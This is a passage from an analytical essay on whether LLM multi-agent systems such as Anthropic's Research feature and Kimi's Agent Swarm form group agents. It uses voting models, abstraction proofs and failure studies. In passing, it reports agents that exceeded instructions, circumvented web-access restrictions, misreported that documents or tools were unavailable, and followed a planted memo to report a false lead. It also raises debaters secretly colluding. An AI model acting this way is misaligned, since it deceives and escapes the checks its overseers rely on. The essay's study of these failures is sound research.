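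They repeated this for three voting mechanisms. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), citizens report their utility functions, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and each country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, a country adopts the middle vote. Under random dictatorship, one randomly drawn citizen's utility function determines the country's choice. The table gives the average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

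| Mechanism | Model error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, treating each country as an agent is exactly right, because its citizens' utilities sum to a function of the same form. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from fitting the model.

Median voting gives no such guarantee. At any moment the country behaves roughly as its middle citizen would, but that citizen is a pivotal voter, not a dictator. A tax can put someone else in the middle, and so can a change in other countries' pollution, because citizens differ in how strongly they respond to it. The country's goal can therefore shift in ways the simpler model doesn't allow for, which may explain some of the extra error, but the shifts are small enough that the model still predicts well.

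### Why a dictator redrawn at random is unpredictable

To see what goes wrong under random dictatorship, one needs to know what a given dictator would choose. Raising $q$ by a small amount raises $Q$ by the same amount, so the dictator's utility is highest where

$$a - 2bq - 2dQ = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q = \frac{a}{2b} - \frac{d}{b}Q.$$

In a country of 200 people, a typical citizen in the simulation has $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.05$ and $d = 0.02$. If the other four countries together produce 5.5 units of pollution, this citizen chooses $q = 2$. Lowering $a$ by 0.07 reduces the choice to 1.5.

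Which citizen is drawn as dictator can matter far more than this. A citizen with $a = 0.58$ and $b = 0.04$ would choose 3 units, and one with $a = 0.38$ and $b = 0.06$ would choose 1. Both pairs of values are within the ranges that Jørgensen and colleagues used. The network is given the interventions but not who becomes dictator, so it has to predict the same level in both cases. The simpler model can't reproduce the spread, because it gives each country one goal and one best response to what the others do.

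The model did worse than the baseline in all five countries, even though Jørgensen and colleagues had supplied part of each country's goal from averages of its citizens' values to help it. A likely reason is that the network picked up accidental patterns in the 1,000 noisy examples, whereas the baseline is an average over many draws.

Despite this failure, a citizen with a goal chose each country's pollution level. Someone who knew which citizen had been drawn in each country could predict every outcome exactly. But the goal changes from draw to draw, so there is no stable goal to attribute to the country.

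### What a fixed dictator would give

Jørgensen and colleagues don't test a dictator who stays in office. The following derivation is not theirs, but it uses only their utility function and definition of abstraction.

Suppose the same citizen always decides for a country. Its pollution is then exactly the dictator's best response,

$$q = \frac{a}{2b} - \frac{d}{b}Q,$$

with the dictator's own $a$, $b$ and $d$. Now model the country as one agent, and set $A$, $B$ and $D$ equal to those three numbers. If an intervention lowers the dictator's $a$, lower $A$ by the same amount. If it affects only other citizens of the country, leave $A$ alone. The model then predicts the country's pollution without error after every intervention, whatever the other countries do. If every country has a fixed dictator, the whole five-country model is a valid abstraction.

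The country passes the test perfectly, but the agent the test detects is the dictator. A high score therefore shows that an agent is present, but not that the agent is a group.

The difference appears when we intervene on the members separately. Two hypothetical countries each have 200 citizens, all with the typical values above. One uses VCG and the other has a fixed dictator. In the table, a tax lowers $a$ by 0.07 for the people it affects, and the pollution of all other countries stays at 5.5.

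| Who pays the tax | Pollution under the dictator | Pollution under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The dictator, or one citizen under VCG | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| The other 199 citizens | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Before the tax, the two countries behave identically. Taxing one citizen under VCG has an effect too small to show at two decimal places. Both countries pass the test without error, but they differ in the translation $\omega$, which depends on everyone's preferences under VCG and on only one person's under the fixed dictator.

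Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues against treating organized groups as black boxes whose beliefs and goals one can read from their outward behaviour. Corver holds that the main evidence should be the beliefs and intentions of the members involved in the group's internal processes. The fixed dictator case supports this, since one cannot tell from the pollution figures alone whose goal they serve. It also shows that one can study those internal processes without reading anyone's thoughts, because it can be enough to change the members' preferences one at a time and watch the result.

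### Whose goal the test finds

Under a fixed dictator, the country's goal reduces to one member's goal. The actor-critic pair differs because its goal, actual reward, belongs to neither the actor nor the critic, even though the actor always chooses the pair's action and the critic always makes its forecasts.

Both the actor and the critic influence the choice. Reversing the critic's ranking of the two roads always makes the actor choose the other road, so the critic's influence is 1. In the dictator's country, the other citizens have an influence of 0. Citizens abroad can affect the country's pollution by changing the world total, but they do so as part of the dictator's circumstances.

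Replacing the actor, the part that decides, with another that also follows the highest forecast changes nothing, and neither does replacing the critic with one trained on the same rewards. The pair keeps its goal because the goal comes from the reward and from how the parts fit together. By contrast, a new dictator brings new values of $a$, $b$ and $d$, so the country's goal changes at once. If dictators changed every ten years, the one-agent model could fit each reign but would fail across several. In the extreme case, a new dictator is drawn for every decision.

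Treating the pair as one agent explains why the parcels change roads when the traffic changes, which the actor's goal alone doesn't explain. One could also work this out from the two parts and their connection, so the gain is mostly simplicity. There is no gain in the dictator's country, because the model of the country is the same as the model of the dictator.

The pair is still not a very convincing group. An actor that only picks the higher of two numbers is closer to the sunflower than to Pettit's robot, and neither part represents a common project. The pair better fits the third possible verdict on planner-led systems, that they are one agent made up of several parts.

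### When no agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that can rule out an agent at the higher level. It has three assumptions:

- Every setting of the mechanisms in the simpler model corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one.
- The translation keeps apart any two situations that the supposed agent's parts could tell apart before acting.
- None of these parts changes its rule for acting, however the rest of the system works.

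If all three hold, the supposed agent is at most a trivial agent. When something else in the system changes, the parts keep following their old rules. The translation has lost no information about what the parts respond to, so the whole keeps its old rule too.

The second assumption rules out cases where a policy only appears to change because the simpler model groups different inputs together. Suppose a porter always admits guests and always turns salesmen away, but the simpler model records both as "visitors". If the visitors used to be guests and are now salesmen, the porter will seem to have adopted a new policy.

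A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and in an ordinary deployed system these are as fixed for the planner as for the subagents. If the weights are the mechanism, neither changes its rule, so we cannot apply the result by arguing that the subagents follow fixed rules while the planner adapts. The proposition would then exclude the planner as an agent along with the group. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar consequence for reinforcement learning. By their definition, a trained policy is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, although the training process that produced it is. The actor-critic pair likewise adapts to new roads only if the critic can still update its forecasts.

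MacDermott and colleagues note that language models can also learn from their prompts. A planner that reads that one of its sources is unreliable may then use that source's reports differently. If the prompt were counted as part of the mechanism, the planner would adapt, but so would a subagent that received the same warning. Whether or not the prompt is counted, Proposition 16 doesn't separate planners from subagents.

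This matters for AI safety via debate, in which two models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters secretly cooperated, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 might provide assurance that they don't. But if the frozen weights are the mechanism, the third assumption would hold for any two deployed models, including two that coordinate through what they write to each other. A useful guarantee would need a description of the system in which adaptation through the prompt counts.

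### Testing a planner and a subagent separately

Jørgensen and colleagues say their framework could be applied to language models that interact through messages or shared memory, but leave this for future work. The fixed dictator case suggests a way to apply it to a planner-led system. One could change the planner's goal and a subagent's goal separately, then see which model best predicts the result.

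Suppose a planner has to choose a supplier of office chairs. North sells the cheapest chairs and South the sturdiest. The experimenter tells the planner to find the lowest price in half the runs and the longest-lasting chairs in the other half. Independently, the experimenter tells a subagent that collects prices either to report them accurately or to favour South. The experimenter has to instruct the subagent directly, because a planner with a new goal would otherwise also write new instructions for its subagents. Each of the four combinations needs many runs, since language models can give different answers to the same request.

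One can then fit two models, one with only the planner's goal and one in which the system's goal depends on both sets of instructions, and test how well each predicts choices in runs with new prices and suppliers. Language models are not perfect maximizers, so requiring an exact best response would be too strict. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a less strict score, which considers systems that pursue a given goal at every level of competence and measures how well the best-fitting one predicts the behaviour.

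If the system follows the planner's instructions regardless of the subagent's, it resembles the country with a fixed dictator. But suppose a planner looking for the cheapest chairs buys from South because the subagent exaggerated North's price. The subagent's goal has changed the result, but the planner may just have believed a false report. A model that includes only the planner's goal would still predict the purchase if it used the reported prices instead of the real ones.

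Experimenters can check this with a second round of runs in which they tell the planner about the bias and let it see the original price lists. If the planner goes back to North, the subagent's goal had affected the choice only by misinforming the planner, which is like a judge who stops trusting an unreliable colleague. If the system still favours South, perhaps because the subagent places the order itself, the planner's goal no longer explains the result.

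Even then, the planner and subagent might merely be interfering with each other. A stable compromise that predicted the system's choices in new situations would be better evidence of a collective goal. For example, the system might pay up to 10% more for sturdier chairs from any supplier, even though the planner's instructions cover only price and the subagent's cover only South.

Measures of coordination could not replace this comparison. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to distinguish groups that act as integrated units from loose collections of individuals. A planner with well-briefed subagents might score as highly integrated on such a measure even if every goal in the system came from the planner.

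## Anthropic's Research system: a lead agent, subagents and a saved plan

An experimenter who wants to change a planner's goal and a subagent's goal separately first has to know which decisions each one makes. Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post on its Research feature gives enough detail to work this out for one commercial system. The feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's files. Anthropic calls the feature's planner the lead agent.

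### A question about computer chips

Suppose a user asks about the semiconductor shortage. The lead agent first decides how much work the question needs, using rules that Anthropic's engineers put in its instructions. A simple factual question needs one agent and 3 to 10 uses of a tool such as web search. A comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 tool uses each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents. The engineers wrote these rules because early versions misjudged the effort needed and sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

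The lead agent writes out its reasoning about the tools and roles it needs, saves its plan and then instructs the subagents. In Anthropic's early versions, these instructions could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

With better instructions, one subagent would cover 2021 and another 2025. Each would still choose its own search terms, judge which results to trust, look for gaps in what it had found and decide when to stop. The lead usually starts three to five subagents at once and waits for all of them to finish. In the 2025 system, the lead could not redirect the subagents while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another.

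The subagents condense their findings before returning them. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000. After the lead agent writes the answer, a separate citation agent goes through the answer and the source documents to find the passages that support the claims.

In 2026, Anthropic's tools for programmers offered two versions of this arrangement. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes one, in which users can define a type of subagent, with its own tools and permissions, for a recurring task, and Claude delegates to it when a task matches the subagent's description. These subagents can report only to the instance that started them, according to *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a developer's guide on alexop.dev.

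Agent teams remove that restriction. A lead still fills the shared task list, starts the teammates and combines their findings. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes uses ordinary subagents when the user wanted a team. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental, and users have to switch it on.

### The developer's own evaluation

Anthropic found that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal set of research tasks. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

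Anthropic ran this evaluation on its own product and did not publish the number of tasks or the scores. If 90.2% is a relative gain on a scale that ends at 100, the single agent can't have scored more than about 52.6, because 52.6 × 1.902 is roughly 100. Anthropic settled on a language model to grade research answers on factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and efficient tool use. Anthropic does not state whether the 90.2% comes from those grades.

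It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from working as a team. In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team typically uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Measuring Fan and colleagues' collaboration gain would require letting the single agent use as many tokens as the whole team, and Anthropic does not report doing this.

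### Who decides what

The table sorts the attitudes in a run by who fixes them.

| Attitude | Who fixes it | What the lead can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user | Interpret the request |
| Standards for effort and sources | Engineers, in the written instructions | Apply them to the case |
| Plan | The lead | Change it whenever reports come in |
| Search choices | Each subagent | Set limits beforehand |
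| Factual findings | Usually the subagent that searched | Reject them or order another search |
| Final claims | The lead | Change them until it hands over the answer |
| Citations | The citation agent | Nothing, since its own work is over |

The system is a dictatorship on the plan and the final claims, because the subagents have no vote to overrule the lead agent. If every subagent concluded that the shortage was over but the lead wrote that it was not, the system would still answer that it was not.

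Supplying the goal doesn't make the user a member of the system, just as ordering a table doesn't make a customer a member of the carpenter's workshop. The goal can still be the lead agent's own. Pettit treats his robot's goal as the robot's own, even though it came from whoever built the robot.

The same goes for the standards engineers wrote. Human testers noticed that early agents chose pages designed to rank high in search results over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers. Anthropic's engineers added guidance on source quality, which helped. A lead agent that follows this guidance has a policy it did not invent, as most employees do.

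Search choices are different because the lead may never learn of them. A subagent may decide to skip a trade magazine that the lead would have trusted, just as the harbour master turned away the *Marigold* before the queen had heard of the ship. The system is therefore a dictatorship only on questions that reach the lead.

### Findings the lead takes on trust

A subagent might report that a factory cut its output by a fifth in 2025. The lead would not have read the pages behind this claim. It could send another subagent to repeat the search, but Anthropic wants subagents to avoid duplicating work. Without duplication, each fact is left to one subagent, and if the lead accepts whatever that subagent reports, the subagent's influence on the finding is 1.

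Some duplication would reduce this influence. Suppose each subagent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The lead asks two of them and starts a third only if they disagree. It then always adopts the answer that a majority of the three would give, and the probability that this answer is wrong is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

compared with 0.1 for a single subagent. Each subagent's influence falls from 1 to 0.18, the probability that the other two would contradict each other. The lead needs 2.18 subagents on average to settle the question instead of one. Instances of one model probably share some errors, such as a weakness for pages that rank well, so the real benefit would be smaller.

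Leads may rarely order such checks. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents had to cooperate or negotiate, each with private documents, tools and instructions. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only where the software forced them to. One lead accepted another agent's quotations from websites without opening any of the sites, and filed its answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions".

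Those agents worked for separate people or organizations, so the finding may not apply to Research in the same way. But a lead has, if anything, less reason to distrust subagents that serve the same user. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related case, in which a chain of model instances had to estimate a probability. The later instances settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

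The lead agent in Research partly resembles the presiding judge who consults her colleagues, because it can reject a report that looks implausible. But the judge had three reports on each question and knew how reliable her colleagues were. A lead agent with one report on each question is closer to the court in which one specialist decides about the contract and another about the breach. That court may reach a conclusion that no judge believes, whereas the lead agent reads all the reports and draws the conclusion itself, so the final claims are still its own.

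### Results that go around the lead

Anthropic also recommends letting a subagent save a long report, chart or program in external storage and pass the lead agent only a reference to it. This avoids losing detail when one instance restates another's work.

Suppose one subagent lists the board members of hardware companies, another lists those of software companies, and the lead forwards both files to the user without opening them. The hardware file lists Ms Ortega as a current director, but the software file includes a note that she has given up all her directorships. The complete answer contradicts itself, although each subagent is consistent and the lead has no opinion about Ms Ortega.

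The lead decided that the user should get both files, but not what they would contain. The system's claims therefore no longer reduce to the lead's, just as the rulings of the court with two specialists don't reduce to either specialist's. There is still little reason to think the system has a mind of its own, because it can't notice the contradiction unless some instance reads both files.

### A new lead with an old plan

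The saved plan becomes important when something interrupts a run. Anthropic built the system to resume from where an error occurred, because restarting is expensive. For very long tasks, Anthropic recommends that agents summarize each finished phase, store essential information and pass further work to instances with empty context windows.

Suppose the lead agent plans to compare the shortages of 2021 and 2025 and to leave out graphics cards. The instance acting as lead then fails, and a new one reads the plan and finishes the answer without graphics cards. One could argue that the deciding member is the instance, the role of lead or the plan itself.

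If the deciding member is the instance, the system has a new dictator that happens to agree with the old one. That view is hard to defend when both are instances of one model. Apart from chance, a language model's output depends on its weights and the text in its context window. Given exactly the same text, the old and new leads would not differ, whereas a queen's successor has a different brain even if she reads the same papers. The old lead would also have had to reread its plan if the beginning of its context had been cut off, and nobody would call that a change of dictator.

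The plan can't be the dictator either, because a text has no attitudes and leaves too many questions open. For example, if a subagent finds that car makers were short of graphics chips in 2025, whichever instance is the lead has to decide whether those chips count as graphics cards, because the plan can't.

It seems best to attribute the decision to the role, which one instance after another can fill. The saved plan could then be the planner's memory, as the notebook is Otto's, or a commitment that binds whoever holds the role, as a treaty binds a new queen. A commitment would bind a new lead even if it disagreed with the plan. Anthropic describes no rule that would stop a new lead from putting the graphics cards back in, so the plan is more like a memory than a treaty. A new lead that has only the plan is like the old one after partial memory loss, because it lacks whatever the old lead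 had learned or inferred but not written down.

One could test how much the plan contributes by giving 100 new leads only the user's request and another 100 both the request and the plan. If 8 leads left out graphics cards without the plan and 95 did so with it, the leads would be getting that decision from the plan rather than reaching it independently. A single run of each would prove little because, as *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out, the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in another on identical inputs.

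Putting a different model in the role of lead would make the test more demanding. If that model judged that the answer should cover graphics cards but left them out because the plan did, the plan would look more like a commitment of the role itself. In practice, Anthropic tries not to disturb agents mid-run, so when it updates the software, it keeps the old version running while it gradually moves traffic to the new one.

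### How multi-agent systems fail

If subagents are instruments, they are often unreliable. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looks for the causes of failure in seven systems, some with a central planner. Its April 2025 version covers more than 200 recorded runs. Human annotators studied over 150 of them and listed 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators then revised the list until they agreed closely when applying it independently. Cemri and colleagues checked a language model's labels against the annotators', then had it label the remaining runs.

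| Category | Share of all failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | Repeating steps (17.14%), not meeting the task's requirements (10.98%) |
| Coordination between agents | 36.94% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.98%), not asking for clarification (11.65%) |
| Checking the result | 21.30% | Stopping too early (7.82%), little or no checking (6.82%) |

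These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a run fails. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for only 0.17% of failures, and departing from an assigned role for 0.50%. Confusion seems to have been much more common than disregard for instructions.

In one run, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had seen in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Nothing suggests that the phone agent wanted the login to fail, though the result would have been the same if it had.

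Cemri and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the systems. ChatDev, which imitates a software company, had a success rate 15.6 percentage points higher on its programming tasks after they added a check of whether the program met the overall aim, with the same model and user requests. The systems they studied ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the shares may be quite different for the models of 2026.

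Shekkizhar and colleagues conducted a successor study with newer models. They distinguish 20 kinds of failure and report which ones occur, but not how often. Some are failures to pass on or understand a task. For example, an agent that delegates part of a purchase may leave out the price limit. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. In other runs, agents exceeded their instructions, and some got around restrictions on their web access when they could not reach a goal by permitted means.

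### Mistakes and competing goals

Error alone doesn't show that a subagent is more than an instrument, since a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is still an instrument. The subagent that investigated the 2021 crisis was trying to carry out the lead's task.

The subagent may have had a goal that the lead lacked, to explain the crisis of 2021, but only because it misread what the lead wanted. If the lead had explained that it meant 2025, the subagent would presumably have dropped 2021. A subagent with a competing goal would keep pursuing it after the explanation, and would look for another way to reach it if the lead blocked one.

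Persistence alone is not enough to show that a system is attached to an outcome. In another of their examples, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev to program the word game Wordle, and the program used a small, fixed list of words. They then asked explicitly for a game without a fixed list and got a fixed list again. It would still be odd to conclude that ChatDev was attached to fixed lists. There would be some reason to think so if someone deleted the list and ChatDev hid a copy in another file.

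In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' security scenarios, a private memo gave an agent the competing goal of covering up the truth about an attack. The agent received both proof of which machine the attacker had used and a false lead, and it reported the false lead. It was an instrument of whoever wrote the memo, but not of the colleagues who relied on its report, so whether something is an instrument depends on whose goals are considered. In Research, every subagent works on the same user request, and Anthropic reports no case of one pursuing a competing goal.

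An error and a competing goal can produce the same output. Some final reports in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs described documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and no agent had asked for them. Without a log of what each agent did, an outsider can't tell whether such a statement is an oversight or a lie.

Agents that get around restrictions fall somewhere between the two. They pursue the lead's goal, but put it above a rule that the lead may care about more. If the lead would rather have no answer than one from a forbidden source, a subagent that uses the source has decided for itself which of the lead's preferences comes first. It has helped to set the goal, like the ministers who decide what protecting trade means. That is a stronger reason than any misreading not to call the subagent an instrument, though it doesn't make the system a group agent.

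### One planner or a group

Someone who considers the lead a single agent with tools can cite almost every step of a run as evidence. The lead decides how many subagents to start, tells each what to do, and uses or discards what they find. When the reports are surprising, the lead alone decides how the system responds. Anthropic's guide to subagents in Claude Code compares them to browser tabs, in which one can follow a tangent without losing the main thread. A person doesn't form a group with their open tabs, even if some of the pages are wrong.

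A defender of the group view would argue that no single instance has examined all the grounds for the answer the user gets. The lead has not read most of the sources, and it finishes before the citation agent decides which passage supports which claim. Engineers set its standards, and its plan can outlast it. Anthropic also warns that small changes to the lead can unpredictably change how the subagents behave, so studying the lead alone isn't enough to predict what the system will do.

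This is good evidence that the answer depends on many contributors, but the answer can still express the lead's view. A historian's book expresses her view even if she relies on research assistants, follows her publisher's rules and leaves the footnotes to an editor. The answer would express the group's own view only if the system could keep a conclusion that the lead rejects, which it can't do in the standard run. A shared model also gives little support here to the idea that all the instances form one agent, as cells form an animal, because Anthropic's evaluation used one model as the lead and another for the subagents.

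The final claims and the plan therefore reduce to the lead's attitudes, while search choices and the contents of unopened files do not. A subagent can have an influence of 1 on a fact it alone investigates, and through that fact on the answer, but it has hardly any influence on the goal. The goal would probably survive the replacement of any instance, including the lead, because the user's request and the saved plan would remain. One would expect the same of a single planner with a good memory.

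The standard run offers no more explanatory gain than the court with a consulting judge. To predict the answer, an observer needs to know the reports but doesn't need to attribute any further beliefs to the whole. When files bypass the lead, treating the whole as an agent can even mislead. An observer who did so would expect the system to notice that Ms Ortega can't both be a director and have given up all her directorships, but the system would send the user both claims.

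## Kimi's Agent Swarm: a planner trained to direct copies of its own model

Anthropic's engineers got the lead agent in Research to delegate well by writing rules into its instructions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi language models, instead trained a planner, which learned from experience when to delegate. The company's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the resulting system, Agent Swarm.

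In one demonstration, Moonshot gave the planner 32 recordings of someone playing a video game, 24 hours in all, and asked it for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player's character gained a level. The planner created one subagent for each recording. Each subagent examined frames from its video and saved its findings in a file. The planner read the files, created nine more subagents to make short clips, and built the page. All 42 instances ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5, so one can ask whether more than one agent was at work.

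### Training only the planner

Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to run a swarm. During this training, the subagents ran on saved earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot adjusted only the planner's weights.

The planner attempts each task several times, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with the average. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The software then makes the planner's choices in the successful attempt more likely and its choices in the others less likely. Those choices include how many subagents to create and what to tell them. The software does not adjust the subagents' choices in this way. Moonshot treats their reports as "environmental observations", like a page that a search engine returns.

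Moonshot froze the subagents partly because training everything at once tends to be unstable, since each instance has to adapt to others that are also changing. It is also hard to tell which instances contributed to a result, because a swarm can find the right answer even if one subagent made a mistake, or the wrong answer even if most did well. Freezing the subagents doesn't entirely solve this, because the planner is still rewarded when a subagent's search succeeds by luck. Over many attempts, though, such luck should help good and bad plans about equally.

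### Rewards for delegating

The planner's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the planner for creating subagents, because planners in training can get stuck doing everything themselves, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. A planner could earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards it for subtasks that its subagents complete. The last term rewards the quality of the final answer.

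Suppose each bonus is worth 0.2 and a correct answer is worth 1. A planner that fails a hard task alone gets 0, while one that fails after its subagents finish their parts gets 0.4, so the planner learns to delegate before it can delegate well. Moonshot gradually reduces the bonus weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training only the final answer is rewarded.

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, measured in critical steps. Each stage counts as the planner's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the planner takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage has 41 critical steps. If it splits the longest job evenly between two subagents, the stage has 21, although the total work is the same.

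Moonshot trained the planner on tasks, such as analysing long documents, that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, but the tasks included no instruction to delegate. Written rules can still lead the planner to delegate when people use the system. In the video game demonstration, the planner had an instruction file with a rule to use subagents for large videos.

### Gains in accuracy and speed

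Moonshot compared the swarm with a single instance of Kimi K2.5 on three sets of tasks. One of them, WideSearch, requires long lists of facts, and its score combines the accuracy and completeness of those lists.

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The single agent scored low on BrowseComp largely because its history outgrew its context window. When the software discarded earlier history each time the context grew too long, the agent scored 74.9, only 3.5 points behind the swarm. Moonshot describes the swarm as "proactive context management", because the subagents' working notes stay out of the planner's context window. The comparison also doesn't equalize the amount of work. The planner could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so ten subagents could make up to 1,000 tool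 calls.

The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given target score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and it saved the most time at the highest target.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which reviews such systems, lists K2.5's reported maximum as 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. The reported maximum for K2.6, a later version, is 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

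Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the launch announcement, Kimi (2026), K3 has a context window of a million tokens, about four times what K2.5 had in these tests. It scored 90.4 on BrowseComp without special context management, well above K2.5's swarm. K3 is also a much larger model, so the longer window may explain only part of the improvement. But a single instance that can hold more text has less need to divide it among subagents. K3 still uses subagents when work can run in parallel, including more than 20 at once for an analysis of gravitational waves. Moonshot did not explain in the announcement how it trained K3 to delegate, so the argument from frozen subagents applies to K2.5.

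### What it means that only the planner learned

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. In this stage of K2.5's training, that test picks out the planner. If Moonshot had rewarded short answers instead of correct ones, the planner would have learned to give different instructions, while the subagents' weights would have stayed the same. Proposition 16 couldn't separate planners from subagents because the planner's weights are also fixed once training ends, but the two have different training histories.

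Moonshot rewards the planner directly for the swarm's final answer, which favours treating the subagents as the planner's instruments. A model doesn't necessarily acquire the goal its training rewarded. But if the swarm has the goal of answering well, the planner is the part most likely to have that goal. In contrast, the actor-critic pair that chose roads for parcels had a goal that belonged to neither part.

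The frozen subagents had also been trained, only earlier. Moonshot took them from intermediate stages of the model's development, when training had already shaped how they search and when they stop. Craftsmen who stopped learning long ago are still agents, even while a new manager is learning to run their workshop. Moonshot froze the subagents because it is hard to tell what each one contributes, not because it had found that they contribute little.

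How much a subagent decides for itself depends on its assignment. The one that analysed the first recording extracted 82 frames that the planner had not specified. If it had skipped a few minutes, it could have missed a rise in level. The planner gave a later subagent the exact command for cutting a ten-second clip. Vague assignments may leave even more to newer models. Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and a K3 subagent could presumably do so on its planner's behalf.

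The planner may also have learned to suit its particular subagents. If they tended to stop at the first plausible source, the planner may have learned to require a second. Someone who studied only the planner would see this requirement but not the reason for it, and more thorough subagents wouldn't need it. Moonshot began with small subagents and later used larger ones, so the planner had some training with different subagents. One could test how much the planner depends on its subagents' habits by giving it subagents from another company.

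Such dependence would not make the subagents fellow members of a group, just as a carpenter who has adjusted to the faults of a saw over years of use does not form a group with it. Only the planner adapted in this training, whereas Hutchins's sailors adapted to one another after their gyrocompass failed.

### One model in every role

All of this assumes that the planner and the subagents are different agents, which some engineers would question. Cho, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* that such systems often use one model in several roles, changing little more than the prompt. They consider many of these systems closer to a single agent that calls tools or other models in sequence.

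La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. In the older research on multi-agent systems, which goes back to the 1980s, agents are supposed to be social, which means working out one another's goals, negotiating and asking for help. But language models mostly learn in isolation to respond to users. They cooperate because an orchestrator or a script makes them, or because someone feeds them each other's output. La Malfa and colleagues therefore call large companies' frameworks "monolithic orchestrators".

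Kimi's planner is a partial exception, since it learned to work with other instances. The subagents had no such training. One of them began work on a recording by noting what "the user" wanted, although the request came from the planner. But another addressed its summary to the main agent, so the subagents were sometimes aware of the arrangement.

*SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system whose planner creates subagents during the run, and these may run on different models. But it is easiest to argue that a swarm is a single agent when the planner and subagents all run on the same model, and one group of researchers has tested the limits of that argument.

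### A team inside one conversation

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single instance could do the work of a team. Their teams follow a program that calls one instance for each role, such as solving a problem or reviewing the solution. In the single-agent version, one instance plays every role in turn. Before each turn, the software adds the next role's instructions to the end of the conversation, and the model can still see everything it wrote in earlier roles.

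Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two versions produce the same conversations with the same probabilities. At step $t$, the model $b$ writes a message

$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_t, h_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ stands for the current role's instructions and $h_{t-1}$ for the record so far. Suppose that tools always respond to the same input in the same way, and that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible record. Suppose also that the model either makes no random choices or makes the same ones in both versions. If the records match so far, the same role comes next and the same model receives the same text, so the next message also matches. Nothing in the formula depends on how many instances there are.

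They then ran the comparison on six public tests with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. AFlow and OneFlow are methods for designing teams automatically. Xu and colleagues developed OneFlow, which favours fewer roles with longer instructions.

| Test | AFlow, separate instances | AFlow, one instance | OneFlow, separate instances | OneFlow, one instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
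| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
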